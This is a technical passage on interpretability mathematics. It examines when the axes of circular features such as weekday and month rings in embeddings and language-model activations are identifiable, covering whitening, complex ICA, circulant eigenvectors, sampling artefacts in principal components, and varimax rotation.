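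The eight transformations in the fifth row are the signed permutations. They clearly belong to G, but proving that nothing else does requires a theorem. Comon proved that, under mild assumptions, a linear map can turn one vector with independent coordinates into another only if it reorders and rescales the coordinates. Every member of G keeps the coordinates independent, and because it preserves lengths, it can rescale them only by 1 or −1. *Uniqueness of real and complex linear independent component analysis revisited* (Theis, 2004) gives a simpler proof. It uses the fact that the logarithm of a density p(a)p(b) is a function of a plus a function of b, so its mixed second derivative is zero. In axes where the coordinates depend on each other, that derivative is nonzero somewhere.

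Whitening can enlarge G, and the ellipse is the extreme case. A rectangle filled with points also has four symmetries before whitening, but whitening makes it a square with eight, so its axes remain identifiable apart from order and signs. In this case, whitening removes only the ordering of the axes by variance. *σ-PCA* proposes a method that keeps this ordering by including the standard deviations in the model instead of dividing by them beforehand. The method can use independence to separate axes with equal variances and still rank the others by variance.

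In general, the symmetries of a whitened distribution correspond to all the invertible linear maps that preserve the original distribution, including non-orthogonal ones. If a map M preserves the distribution of the coefficients c, it also preserves their covariance matrix S, so MSMᵀ = S. For the whitened coefficients z = Wc, the corresponding map is WMW⁻¹, which is orthogonal because MSMᵀ = S and WSWᵀ is the identity.

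Whitening can erase the order of the seven weekdays if an interpreter works with more than a plane. If the average activations for the seven days have equal weight and span six dimensions, as seven points generally do, a linear map about their centre can carry out any reordering of the days. Whitening makes all of these maps orthogonal and the seven points equally distant from one another, so G has 7! = 5,040 members. The order is lost even if the unwhitened points lay very close to a ring. An interpreter who wants the ring must find its plane before whitening, or whiten only the coefficients in that plane.

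Unequal weights can remove most of the weekday ring's 14 symmetries. If the five working days are equally frequent in a corpus, and Saturday and Sunday are rarer by the same amount, only the identity and one reflection survive. The reflection swaps Saturday with Sunday, Friday with Monday and Thursday with Tuesday, and leaves Wednesday fixed. The distribution then singles out one line, which runs from Wednesday to the middle of the weekend. If all seven frequencies differ, only the identity remains. But these results depend on how often the texts mention each day. A corpus of church newsletters could produce a different line from the same model, even with every day's activation in the same place.

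Scatter around the seven points has a similar effect if it favours a direction. Equal Gaussian scatter in every direction preserves all 14 symmetries. In the experiments of Gupta and colleagues, though, much of the scatter on web text came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days in the same way. If that shift is Gaussian, independent of the day, and varies more along one line than another, then a member of G must preserve both the cycle and the elongated scatter. Only the identity and at most one reflection can do so. The cloud of points then has well-defined axes, but they come from variation in the preceding words, and the weekday cycle itself still has all 14 symmetries.

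### Seven axis pairs for weekdays and three for months

The order and signs of two axes rarely matter to an interpreter, who would count "Monday, then the perpendicular" and "the perpendicular, then minus Monday" as the same choice. The number of distinct choices is therefore the size of G divided by the number of its members that only swap or flip the chosen axes.

Suppose a rule requires one axis to pass through a point of the cycle. For the ideal weekday ring, choosing Monday gives the Monday line and the line perpendicular to it as axes. Only two of the ring's 14 symmetries map this pair of lines to itself, the identity and the reflection across the Monday line. The half turn is not a symmetry, because the point opposite Monday lies midway between Thursday and Friday. Dividing 14 by 2 gives seven pairs of axes, one for each day. The perpendicular axis in each pair does not pass through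 any day. For Monday, it falls between Tuesday and Wednesday, about 13 degrees short of Wednesday.

The ring of months has more symmetries and fewer distinct pairs. A quarter turn moves each month three places and a half turn moves it six, so all eight signed permutations of the axes through January are symmetries of the ring. That leaves 24/8 = 3 pairs:

- January and July on one axis, April and October on the other
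- February and August on one axis, May and November on the other
- March and September on one axis, June and December on the other

For n points evenly spaced on a ring, the number of pairs of perpendicular axes with at least one axis through a point is n if n is odd, n/4 if n is a multiple of four, and n/2 for other even n. A ring of four seasons has only one such pair, so requiring an axis to pass through a point fixes the axes up to order and signs.

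A different rule can place the axes elsewhere. If an axis must pass midway between two neighbouring months, there are again three pairs of axes, each 15 degrees from one in the list. For weekdays that rule changes nothing, because a line midway between two neighbouring days also passes through the day opposite. An axis at an angle with no special relation to the points usually has 14 equally good versions for weekdays and six for months, and no rule that uses only the distribution could choose among them.

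The same count explains why the separation theorem of Szabó and colleagues covers the months but not the weekdays. The theorem requires a source to have a complete set of perpendicular axes along which the entropy of its projection is minimal. If a quarter turn leaves the source unchanged, then turning a direction of minimal entropy by a quarter turn gives a second one perpendicular to it, and the two form such a set.

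With seven equally blurred days on the weekday ring, a projection's entropy is the same in opposite directions and repeats from day to day, so it repeats every 25.7 degrees. A right angle is three and a half such steps. If the minima lie on the lines through the days, the perpendicular to any one of them therefore falls halfway between two others, and no two minimal directions are at right angles. An orthonormal pair can then include only one minimal direction, and the second axis is set by orthogonality.

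These counts assume an exact cycle, unlimited data and unlabelled points. In a finite sample, how clearly a seven-point cycle differs from a circle depends on higher-order statistics. Knowing which point is Monday rules out 12 of the 14 symmetries, and knowing which neighbour is Tuesday rules out the remaining reflection.

### A ring with a second harmonic

A feature can also run round a closed curve that no plane contains. The simplest example in four dimensions is

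c(t) = (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t)

where t is uniformly distributed from 0 to 360 degrees. While the first two coefficients go once around a circle, the last two go around another circle twice. The second pair is called the second harmonic.

The four coefficients are uncorrelated and each has variance 1/2, so the covariance matrix is the same in all orthonormal axes. It therefore leaves open every transformation in O(4), where a rotation has six free angles. Theorems about independent subspaces do not narrow this set, because the curve is a single irreducible block, whereas two independent parts would fill at least a surface.

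The distribution itself allows far fewer rotations. We can write each pair of coefficients as one complex number, z₁ = cos t + i sin t and z₂ = cos 2t + i sin 2t. Then z₂ = z₁² at every point of the curve, so the average of z₁² times the complex conjugate of z₂ is 1. Turning the first plane by an angle a and the second by b multiplies this average by exp(i(2a − b)), so the distribution can stay the same only if b equals 2a, apart from full turns. For example, turning the first plane by 30 degrees requires turning the second by 60 degrees. If we turn only the first plane, the point at t = 0 moves from (1, 0, 1, 0) to (0.866, 0.5, 1, 0), which is not on the curve. The point on the curve with that first pair is (0.866, 0.5, 0.5, 0.866).

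This calculation considers only rotations that keep each plane in place, but the only others possible are those combined with one reflection. As t increases, the point moves along the curve at the constant speed √5. An orthogonal transformation preserves distances along the curve, so one that maps the curve to itself can only shift t by a constant, with or without first reversing its direction. Shifting t by a rotates the two planes by a and 2a, and reversing t changes the signs of both sines. Because the curve spans all four dimensions, where its points go determines the transformation.

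G has shrunk from a six-parameter group to a one-parameter family of rotations, together with their mirror versions. Of the six angles, the distribution determines the four that tilt the planes and the phase of the second plane relative to the first. It doesn't determine where t = 0 lies on the curve or in which direction t increases. Once an interpreter places the first axis through a point of the ring, the axes in the second plane are fixed too, except for conventions about order and signs. With two independent circles, each plane would still have a free angle.

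A second harmonic of a different size hardly changes the result. If the last two coefficients are half as large as the first two, their variances are a quarter as large, so principal component analysis can find the two planes but not the angle inside each. The relation between z₂ and z₁² then links the two angles as before.

If t takes only seven equally spaced values, one for each day, the one-parameter family becomes a finite set. The squared distances between days one, two and three places apart are 3.20, 6.25 and 4.55, all different, so a symmetry must send neighbours to neighbours. Only the 14 symmetries of the weekday cycle do this, and the extra two dimensions remove none of them. A third harmonic of the same size would add thousands of symmetries, because the seven points would then be equally far apart, as they are after whitening in six dimensions.

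### Circular and noncircular complex sources

Signal engineers have studied a related problem for decades, because they often represent radio and audio signals as complex numbers. A complex source a + ib takes values in a plane, and multiplying it by exp(iθ) rotates that plane by θ. Complex-valued independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover independent sources s from mixtures x = As, where the entries of A are complex. Eriksson and Koivunen (2006), in *Complex Random Vectors and ICA Models*, work out when this is possible and how much freedom remains in each source.

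They use two averages for a source with mean zero. The covariance, the average of |s|², measures its overall size. The pseudo-covariance is the average of s², without the absolute value, and it measures whether the plane has a direction of greater variance. The ratio

λ = |average of s²| / average of |s|²

is the circularity coefficient. It lies between 0 and 1 and stays the same when a complex constant multiplies the source. If the greatest and smallest variances in the plane are v₁ and v₂, then λ = (v₁ − v₂)/(v₁ + v₂). A source with equal variance in every direction has λ = 0, one with variances in the ratio 3 to 1 has λ = 0.5, and one that stays on a line has λ = 1.

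To separate the sources, Eriksson and Koivunen first whiten the complex mixtures. They then factor the pseudo-covariance matrix of the whitened mixtures as UΛUᵀ, where U is unitary (the complex counterpart of orthogonal) and Λ is diagonal with the circularity coefficients as its entries, and apply the conjugate transpose of U to the whitened mixtures. If the coefficients are all different, this determines each source with a nonzero coefficient up to its sign, and a source whose coefficient is zero up to a factor exp(iθ) for any θ.

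In the table's terms, λ > 0 describes an ellipse before whitening. Whitening in real coordinates would make that ellipse round and remove the evidence about its axes. Complex whitening preserves its shape, because multiplying by a complex number rotates and scales the whole plane but cannot stretch it in just one direction. This restriction on the mixing also makes the problem easier in other ways. Eriksson and Koivunen prove that their model is separable exactly when A has full column rank and no two Gaussian sources have the same circularity coefficient.

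One of their examples shows both outcomes with two Gaussian sources. The first has twice as much variance along its real axis as along its imaginary axis, so λ = 1/3. The second has equal variance in every direction, so λ = 0. If their four coordinates are mixed by an arbitrary real matrix, the two planes cannot be separated, as with any two Gaussian planes. If the mixture is complex, both planes are identifiable, and so are the axes of the first, up to sign, but the rotation of the second plane remains undetermined.

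How well a finite sample fixes the phase depends on λ, which Loesch and Yang write as γ in *Cramér-Rao Bound for Circular and Noncircular Complex Independent Component Analysis*. They find that, with L samples of noncircular Gaussian sources that have different values of γ, no unbiased estimator of a source's own complex gain (its size and phase together) can have a variance below 1/(4Lγ²). After removing the part due to size, 1,000 samples leave a typical phase error of at least 1.6 degrees when γ is 0.5 and about 9 degrees when it is 0.1. The bound grows without limit as γ approaches zero, and at zero the data contain no information about the phase.

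"Circular" has two meanings in this literature, and the weekday ring meets only the weaker one. Loesch and Yang call a source strictly circular if multiplying it by exp(iα) leaves its density unchanged for every α. They note that this is much stronger than the condition that s² averages to zero, which some noncircular sources also meet. An n-point cycle with n ≥ 3 is one such source. For the ideal weekdays, s² takes seven evenly spaced values that average to zero, so λ = 0 and the method of Eriksson and Koivunen leaves the phase free. But s⁷ equals 1 for every day in the original axes, and a turn by α multiplies it by exp(7iα), which equals 1 only at the seven multiples of 51.4 degrees. A method that uses seventh powers could therefore narrow the phase to seven values. For months, twelfth powers could narrow it to twelve.

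Being able to write a weekday plane's two coordinates as one complex number is not enough to justify applying the separability theorem to a language model. The theorem assumes that every source is such a plane and that the mixing rotates and scales each plane as a unit, without distortion. A network may write a ring more strongly along one direction than another, which no complex multiplication can do. This would turn a uniform circle into an ellipse with λ above zero and identifiable axes. Those axes would come from the network's stretching, since the points on the original circle have no preferred direction.

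## Principal components of a circular feature and why their directions are often arbitrary

To study the weekday ring, a researcher must first find its plane, usually by principal component analysis. A common method is to average the activations for each day, subtract the mean of the seven averages, and compute the directions of greatest variance. The software returns two perpendicular directions in the plane, sorted by variance. But if the seven averages are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, every direction in the plane has variance 1/2, so treating these two as the feature's axes is arbitrary.

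The two leading components may not span the plane that contains the circle. In Gupta and colleagues' clock-time sentences, differences between hours accounted for 99 per cent of the variance along the first component, and differences between days accounted for 96 per cent of the variance in the plane of the next two. If each day appears with the same set of hours, averaging over the hours before the analysis cancels most of the clock-time variation.

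### Why month words form a ring

Karkada and colleagues derive the ring from text statistics for word embeddings, the lists of numbers that simple models such as word2vec learn for each word from the words that occur near it. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j occur close together. The statistic that matters is

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

which is positive when the two words occur together more often than chance would predict. Earlier work showed that the learned embeddings approximately reproduce the leading eigenvectors of M, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue's size. The principal components of the month words therefore come from the block of M that covers the months.

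The four seasons are a smaller example. Suppose each entry of the matrix depends only on how far apart the two seasons are, so that it is *a* for a season with itself, *b* for neighbours and *c* for opposites.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | a | b | c | b |
| Spring | b | a | b | c |
| Summer | c | b | a | b |
| Autumn | b | c | b | a |

Each row is the row above moved one place to the right, so the matrix is circulant. Multiplying it by (1, 0, −1, 0), which contrasts winter with summer, gives a − c times the same list, so this list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue a − c. The list (0, 1, 0, −1), which contrasts spring with autumn, has the same eigenvalue, and so does the sum of the two, (1, 1, −1, −1), which contrasts winter and spring with summer and autumn. Someone could sensibly label any of these three contrasts, and the matrix gives no basis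 for preferring one.

For months, number January 0 and December 11, and write C(d) for the entry that belongs to two months d apart. A wave that completes k cycles a year has the value cos(30km°) in month m. Multiplying the circulant matrix by this wave returns the wave times

λₖ = Σ C(d) cos(30kd°)

with d running from 0 to 11. The sine terms cancel because going d months forward gives the same entry as going d months back. The wave sin(30km°) has the same eigenvalue, for the same reason. The months therefore have five such pairs, for k from 1 to 5. Two waves are left without a partner. One is constant, and centring removes it. The other, at k = 6, alternates between +1 and −1 from month to month. The seven weekdays have three pairs and a constant.

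Because the two members of a pair share an eigenvalue, any mixture of them is also an eigenvector. The mixture

cos φ cos(30km°) + sin φ sin(30km°) = cos(30km° − φ)

is the same wave with its peak moved, and sin(30km° − φ) is its perpendicular partner. With k = 1, setting φ to zero puts the peak in January, and setting it to 45 degrees puts the peak midway between February and March. Both choices give a valid pair of principal components with the same variances. The precise form of the theorem accordingly fixes the embedding only up to an orthogonal transformation among components with equal eigenvalues.

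The theory also explains why the first two principal components trace a circle. In Wikipedia, the excess co-occurrence of two months falls roughly exponentially with the interval between them, so λₖ shrinks as k grows. The once-a-year wave therefore has the largest variance, followed by the twice-a-year wave. Adding this second harmonic to the circle produces the saddle shape seen in three-dimensional plots.

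### Tests on embeddings and language models

Karkada and colleagues built embeddings for the 25,000 most frequent words in 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles, counting words up to 16 places apart and giving closer pairs more weight. The month vectors followed the predicted curves, as did the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, on prompts ending with the name of a month. The theory covers only the word embeddings, so the agreement with Gemma is an empirical finding.

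May was an exception in the word embeddings because "may" is also a common verb, so the researchers left it out when computing the components. Gemma also misplaced May when given only the word, and the distortion lasted through all its layers. When the prompt made clear that the word was a month, the distortion faded from layer to layer. A month displaced like this breaks the symmetry, so it can give the components a direction unrelated to the calendar.

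In another test, they removed the direct evidence about how months relate to each other. Their abstract describes deleting every sentence in which two months occur together, but in the reported experiment they instead replaced each month-month frequency with the value expected by chance, which sets that block of M to zero. Embeddings of 1,000 dimensions still placed the months around a circle in the right order (again with May excluded), and the inner products between month vectors closely matched the removed statistics.

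This happens because many other words also vary with the season. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The accompanying proof assumes a large number N of seasonal words spread evenly over the year. By a standard result in matrix theory, a small change to a matrix turns its eigenvectors by roughly the size of the change divided by the gap to the neighbouring eigenvalue. Here the gaps between one pair of eigenvalues and the next grow in proportion to N, while the edit changes only 144 entries, so the eigenvectors turn very little when N is large.

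That argument shows that the plane is stable, but it doesn't apply to the axes inside the plane. The two components in a pair have equal eigenvalues, so even a tiny change to the data can rotate them by any angle. The circle can remain while the first component shifts from pointing at one month to pointing at another.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found the same ring with a different kind of model. They recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each chunk of Wikipedia text and trained an autoencoder to compress that record into 1,000 numbers and reconstruct it. The twelve month columns in the data formed a circle when projected onto their principal components, and so did the twelve month vectors in the trained network. "Christmas" lay in December's direction, so the presence of "December" can help reconstruct "Christmas".

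This autoencoder has the same rotational freedom as a SASA group, because its reconstruction uses the weight matrix W only in the product WᵀW. This holds even though the output passes through a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. In the linear version, the best WᵀW projects onto the subspace spanned by the leading principal components, so training determines only that subspace.

But cyclic correlations in the data don't always produce a ring. Prieto and colleagues also trained small autoencoders on twelve artificial features with cyclic correlations. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to suppress interference between the two members of each pair. If six such pairs lie on six perpendicular lines, those lines are a natural set of axes. The correlations are equally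 cyclic in both cases, so the geometry has to be measured in the network and can't be inferred from the data.

### Which symmetries force equal eigenvalues

The paired eigenvalues follow more directly from symmetry. Shifting every month forward by one leaves the matrix unchanged, so shifting an eigenvector forward by one gives an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. A once-a-year wave shifted by a month is not a multiple of the original, so its eigenvalue must belong to at least two dimensions. The alternating wave only changes sign when shifted, so it can have an eigenvalue to itself.

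Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend this argument to symmetries other than shifts around a cycle. They assume that a group of transformations can carry any word in a family to any other without changing the matrix. The components then fall into blocks, each spanning a space that the group maps to itself and that contains no smaller such space. All the components in a block have the same eigenvalue, so the block's axes are arbitrary. For months, the main blocks are the planes of sine and cosine waves. For points on a sphere whose co-occurrence depends only on the angle between them, the blocks have three, five, seven and so on dimensions.

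They tested the sphere on published activations of Mistral Large 2 for 188 stars and constellations. The three-dimensional block was spread over the first four components because the leading component mostly separated stars from constellations. Clock time had interfered with the weekday analysis in much the same way. After a fitted rotation, the best-matching three-dimensional space had an average cosine of 0.92 with the true sky positions, compared with 0.12 when the objects were shuffled.

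Sequences with two ends, such as historical years, behave differently. Karkada and colleagues assume that co-occurrence between years falls exponentially with the interval, and they find that every component then has its own eigenvalue, so the components are determined up to sign. The components still depend on which years the analyst includes, because they are waves stretched over the selected period. Analysing 1900 to 2020 instead of 1700 to 2020 gives a different first component.

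### Paired eigenvalues in the month data

Real statistics are only approximately cyclic. Storan and colleagues measured how far the month statistics depart from exact cyclic symmetry in text8, a 17-million-word extract from Wikipedia. The average for each interval between months explained 87 per cent of the variation among the entries of the month matrix. The first four components formed two planes.

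| | Once-a-year plane | Twice-a-year plane |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues of the two components | 2.17 and 1.59 | 0.88 and 0.76 |
| Share of each component made up of the predicted waves | 0.99 and 0.86 | 0.92 and 0.88 |
| Predicted step from one month to the next | 30° | 60° |
| Median measured step | 31° | 66° |

A random direction would have a share of about 0.17, so the identification of the two planes is secure. The eigenvalues alone would be weaker evidence, because the gap within the first pair (0.58) is not much smaller than the gap between the first and second pairs (0.71).

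The cosine between the predicted and measured positions averaged 0.96 across the months. With the month labels shuffled, the mean was 0.35, and 95 per cent of the 500 shuffles scored below 0.53. "May" occurred 19,115 times in text8, about six times as often as a typical month. Keeping only the occurrences next to a number or another month left 3,129 and raised the mean cosine from 0.90 to 0.96.

Before computing these cosines, Storan and colleagues aligned the prediction with the data by a separate orthogonal transformation in each plane, chosen to bring the two sets of points as close together as possible. This is legitimate because the theory doesn't specify those transformations, but it means the cosines can't show whether a plane has preferred axes. The fit takes January's angle and the direction in which the year runs from the data, so rotating the measured plane by 20 degrees beforehand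 would not change the cosine. The fitting also explains why shuffled labels score well above zero.

The radii of the predicted circles also come from the data, since they are calculated from averages of the same month matrix. The score of 0.96 is therefore strong evidence for the order and spacing of the months in the two planes, but it is no evidence that either component of a pair has its own meaning.

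### A Monday axis produced by sampling

If the eigenvalues in a pair differ slightly, the software returns definite directions. Uneven sampling is enough to cause this. Take the ideal weekday ring and suppose that Monday makes up 0.22 of the sample and each other day 0.13. The points haven't moved. In the original axes, with Monday at (1, 0), the variances follow in four steps:

1. Treat the sample as seven days with weight 0.13 each, plus an extra 0.09 on Monday. The seven equal weights balance, so the mean is (0.09, 0).
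2. The squares of the seven first coordinates add up to 3.5. The average squared first coordinate is therefore 0.13 × 3.5 + 0.09 = 0.545, and subtracting the squared mean, 0.0081, leaves a variance of about 0.537.
3. The second coordinate is zero on Monday, so the extra weight adds nothing and the variance is 0.13 × 3.5 = 0.455.
4. Reflecting the ring across the Monday line leaves the weights unchanged, so the covariance is zero.

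The first component points exactly at Monday and accounts for 54 per cent of the variance in the plane. A researcher could easily call it a "start of the week" axis, but it points that way only because of the surplus of Monday sentences.

The first component need not point toward the day whose weight determines its direction. If Monday has weight 0.10 and the other days have weight 0.15 each, the first component is perpendicular to Monday. If the five working days have weight 0.16 each and Saturday and Sunday have weight 0.10 each, the variances along the two components are about 0.537 and 0.451, and the first component points a quarter of the way from Monday to Tuesday. It contrasts Monday and Tuesday with Thursday and Friday, so it would naturally be labeled "early against late in the week", even though the lower weight on Saturday and Sunday determines its direction.

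A single formula covers all these cases. Write each point as a complex number s = c₁ + ic₂. For points on the unit circle, the difference between the two variances is

|average of s² − (average of s)²|

Here the average of s², called the pseudo-covariance in complex ICA, equals the average of exp(2i times the angle). This is the ring's angular harmonic of order 2, and it measures twofold unevenness in how the points are spread around the circle. The principal components depend only on this unevenness and the position of the mean.

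### Resampling and reweighting

Chance alone can produce a gap of this size. If each day is equally likely, the two variances in N independent draws differ on average by about 0.89/√N. That is 0.028 for 1,000 draws and 0.089 for 100, slightly more than the gap of 0.082 in the Monday example. Sampling noise then determines the direction of the first component.

An analyst can check by resampling whether the gap between the two eigenvalues is due to chance. This involves drawing a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, recomputing the components, and repeating the process a few hundred times. If the gap is due to chance, the direction of the first component will vary by tens of degrees within the plane, while the plane itself barely moves. The check relies on these angles because the size of the gap can mislead. The larger eigenvalue always comes first, so the gap is never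 negative, and an interval for it that lies above zero is not evidence of a real difference. Aligning each new pair of components with the original pair before measuring the angles would undo the rotation that the check is meant to measure.

The unit of resampling matters too, because words in the same document are not independent. For the months, Storan and colleagues divided their corpus into 40 continuous segments and drew 40 of these with replacement, 300 times. They used the resulting samples to compute intervals for the eigenvalues. One could also use these samples to measure how much the principal components rotate from sample to sample.

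Resampling would not reveal that the Monday axis is false in a large dataset. The axis in the example varies from sample to sample by about 8 degrees with 1,000 sentences and about 2.4 degrees with 10,000, but it keeps pointing at Monday because every new sample contains the same surplus.

To detect that surplus, reweight the days. Give each sentence a weight inversely proportional to the number of sentences for its day, so that every day counts for one seventh, and compute both the mean and the covariance with these weights. In the example, both variances become 0.5 and the Monday axis disappears. (Computing the components from seven daily averages, as in the recipe at the start, has the same effect on a ring without scatter.)

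An axis can pass both checks and still be a poor guide to what caused it. Suppose the days have equal weight but Monday sits 10 degrees closer to Tuesday than even spacing would put it. The variances are then about 0.525 and 0.475, and a large enough sample will give the same axis every time. This axis reflects the arrangement of the seven points, but it points within 2 degrees of Tuesday even though Monday is the day that moved.

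Weighting the days equally is the natural choice for finding where the model places them, but a description of the activations that ordinary text produces should keep the days' natural frequencies.

When values don't fall into a few categories, the weights can come from an estimate of density. The sky objects cover the sphere unevenly, so Storan and colleagues weighted each one in inverse proportion to the density of objects around its true position. Those positions come from astronomy, so the weights don't depend on the model. Estimating density from the activations instead would be risky, because it would even out any real concentration of points along with the unevenness caused by sampling.

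### Centring, whitening and the inner product

Centring the data also affects the axes. Without it, principal component analysis measures distance from the origin of activation space. Suppose the seven days lie on a ring of radius 1 and share an offset of 0.5 towards Monday. The mean squared coordinates are then 0.75 along the Monday line and 0.5 across it, so the analysis finds a Monday axis even though the days are evenly spaced. Subtracting the mean removes this axis. Gupta and colleagues found that when the preceding words shift all seven days together, a separate mean must be subtracted for each context.

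When the statistics are exactly cyclic, centring removes the constant wave and leaves every other component unchanged. Centring does change the components for a feature that represents years. The mean must also use the same weights as the covariance. If an analyst weights the days equally but subtracts the Monday-heavy mean from the earlier example, the mean squared coordinates are 0.508 and 0.5, so a slight preference for the Monday axis returns.

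Whitening makes the variances equal, but it doesn't correct the sampling that made them differ. Whitening the Monday-heavy sample shrinks the circle of days along the Monday line relative to the perpendicular direction, making it an ellipse. If the analyst then weights the days equally, the variance is 0.93 along the Monday line and 1.10 perpendicular to it, so the first component is perpendicular to Monday. Reweighting should therefore come before whitening.

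The inner product, which defines lengths and right angles, is the easiest of the three choices to overlook. Stretching an even ring by 8.6 per cent along the Monday line produces the same ratio of variances as the Monday-heavy sample, but reweighting the days doesn't remove the stretch. Whether the ring counts as stretched depends on the inner product. The usual dot product weights every coordinate of the activation equally, while a different inner product could place the same seven points on a perfect circle. Whitening amounts to choosing the inner product under which the data have equal variance in every direction.

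Even for word embeddings, the training objective may not determine whether the months form a circle or an ellipse. Word2vec learns two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context. In the version that Karkada and colleagues analyse, the objective depends only on products between the two kinds of vector. A change in the context vectors can therefore compensate for any invertible linear map of the word vectors, including one that stretches a circle into an ellipse.

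To obtain a definite shape, they assume that the context vectors start training as a rotated copy of the word vectors. Gradient descent with very small steps then keeps the two sets balanced, and the months form a circle with equal variances. If training started from an unbalanced state, the same statistics could produce an ellipse. Its first component would be stable under resampling and reweighting, but the direction of that component would depend on the starting values.

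## Searching for preferred axes with higher-order statistics

Whitening gives every direction in the weekday plane the same variance. Any remaining evidence about axes must come from higher-order statistics, which are averages of third, fourth and higher powers of the coefficients, or of other functions that are not quadratic. In a plane the search for such evidence is simple, because a direction is a single angle:

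1. Subtract the mean and whiten the two coefficients, after any reweighting of the sample.
2. For each angle θ from 0 to 180 degrees, in small steps, compute every point's projection y = z₁ cos θ + z₂ sin θ.
3. Average a chosen function of y, such as y⁴, over all the points. This average is the contrast function.
4. Plot the average against θ and look for peaks and troughs, which are the candidate axes.

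If the curve is flat, the chosen function does not favour any direction. A curve from a finite sample is never exactly flat, so the analyst needs to know how much it would vary by chance. To estimate this, the analyst can give every point a random angle while keeping its distance from the centre, then whiten the points again and repeat the sweep. A few hundred repetitions show how much the highest and lowest values differ for an isotropic cloud with the same distances. Each repetition has to include the whole sweep, because the best of 180 angles will look better than one fixed in advance.

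A curve that varies more than almost all of these repetitions shows that the distribution is not isotropic. Uneven sampling could still be the cause, so the reweighting and resampling checks used for principal components are needed here too.

### Kurtosis, varimax and absolute values

Kurtosis measures how much of a distribution lies far out in its tails. For a projection with mean 0 and variance 1, it is the average of y⁴. A Gaussian has kurtosis 3 in every direction, and statisticians call a distribution with a higher value leptokurtic, or heavy-tailed. If the two coordinates are independent and both have kurtosis κ, expanding the fourth power gives

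kurtosis at angle θ = 3 + (κ − 3)(3 + cos 4θ)/4

For heavy-tailed coordinates, this curve peaks at the two axes and is lowest midway between them. If κ is below 3, the peaks and troughs swap. If κ is exactly 3, the curve is flat, even if the coordinates are not Gaussian.

Henry Kaiser's 1958 varimax criterion is the most widely used rotation rule in factor analysis. According to *Matching Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis* (2025), rotations of this kind aim to make many loadings nearly zero and the rest large. Varimax does this by maximising the variance of the squared entries in each column. It can also be applied to coefficients, and for whitened coefficients it amounts to choosing the perpendicular axes with the largest total kurtosis.

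In a plane, varimax has an exact solution. Write a point as the complex number s = z₁ + iz₂, with distance r from the centre and angle φ. Its fourth powers along two perpendicular axes, at θ and θ + 90°, add up to

r⁴(3 + cos 4(φ − θ))/4

The best θ is therefore a quarter of the angle of the average of s⁴, and no sweep is needed. If that average is zero, every pair of axes scores the same.

The sum of absolute values measures sparsity more directly. *Sparse estimation via nonconcave penalized likelihood in a factor analysis model* (2012) uses it as an example from a family of criteria that add up a penalty on each loading. *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using Lᵖ Losses and Related Inference Problems* (2022) replaces the absolute values with their p-th powers and also allows axes that are not perpendicular. Unlike kurtosis, these criteria are minimised.

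The table compares kurtosis and the mean absolute projection for whitened distributions. The sparse coordinates in the first row are independent. Each is zero 90 per cent of the time and otherwise takes one of two opposite values with equal probability.

| Points in the plane | Directions compared | Kurtosis | Mean absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sparse coordinates | An axis; a diagonal | 10; 6.5 | 0.316; 0.425 |
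| Uniform square | Parallel to a side; a diagonal | 1.8; 2.4 | 0.866; 0.816 |
| Gaussian | Any | 3 | 0.798 |
| Uniform circle | Any | 1.5 | 0.900 |
| Four seasons | Through a season; midway between two | 2; 1 | 0.707; 1 |
| Seven weekdays | Through a day; perpendicular to a day | 1.5; 1.5 | 0.908; 0.885 |
| Twelve months | Through a month; midway between two | 1.5; 1.5 | 0.880; 0.911 |

For the sparse coordinates, both criteria give the independent axes. For the square, maximising kurtosis gives the diagonals, as does minimising the sum of absolute values, so finding the independent axes requires minimising kurtosis instead. For weekdays and months, kurtosis is the same in every direction.

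Uneven sampling can produce a preferred varimax axis even after whitening. In the earlier sample, where Monday had weight 0.22 and every other day 0.13, the kurtosis values along two perpendicular axes sum to 3.12 when one axis points at Monday and 3.00 when the axes are rotated by 45 degrees. Varimax therefore selects the axis through Monday. With equal weights, the sum is 3 at every angle, so no axis is preferred.

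### When varimax recovers the factors behind the data

Rohe and Zeng (preprint 2020, journal article 2023) show that, with unlimited data, varimax can recover the factors that generated the data, apart from their order and signs. This holds when the factors are independent of one another, each has kurtosis above 3, and the rows of the factor matrix are independent draws from the same distribution.

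Rohe and Zeng also connect heavy tails with sparsity. Any factor that is zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always, has kurtosis above 3. A factor that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise meets this condition only if p is below about 0.21 or above about 0.79. They call this restriction awkward and note that other rotations from independent component analysis would avoid it.

Another theorem covers noisy, mostly empty data tables. As the table grows, the error in every row of the estimated factors shrinks to zero, provided the number of informative entries in each row also grows fast enough. The error shrinks slowly, roughly as the inverse fourth root of that number.

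As an illustration, they analysed a table recording which of 102,660 words occurred in each of 300,000 New York Times articles. They computed 50 principal components, discarded twelve dominated by a few articles, and kept the leading eight of the rest. When they plotted these components in pairs, the points were concentrated along streaks from the centre, and varimax rotation aligned the streaks with the axes.

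The psychologist Louis Thurstone recommended looking for such streaks in 1947. He also drew points spread evenly inside a circle and warned that such a figure "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn", unless an interpretation happens to seem right. The warning also applies to a weekday plane, because an interpreter can find a plausible label for many of its directions.

One of Rohe and Zeng's extensions allows factors that depend on each other. If each row belongs to exactly one cluster, only one of its factors is nonzero, so the factors cannot be independent. Varimax still recovers the clusters, as long as the analyst does not centre the data first. This could help with a block that has a separate dimension for each of seven categories, but not with seven weekdays in a plane, which has only two dimensions.

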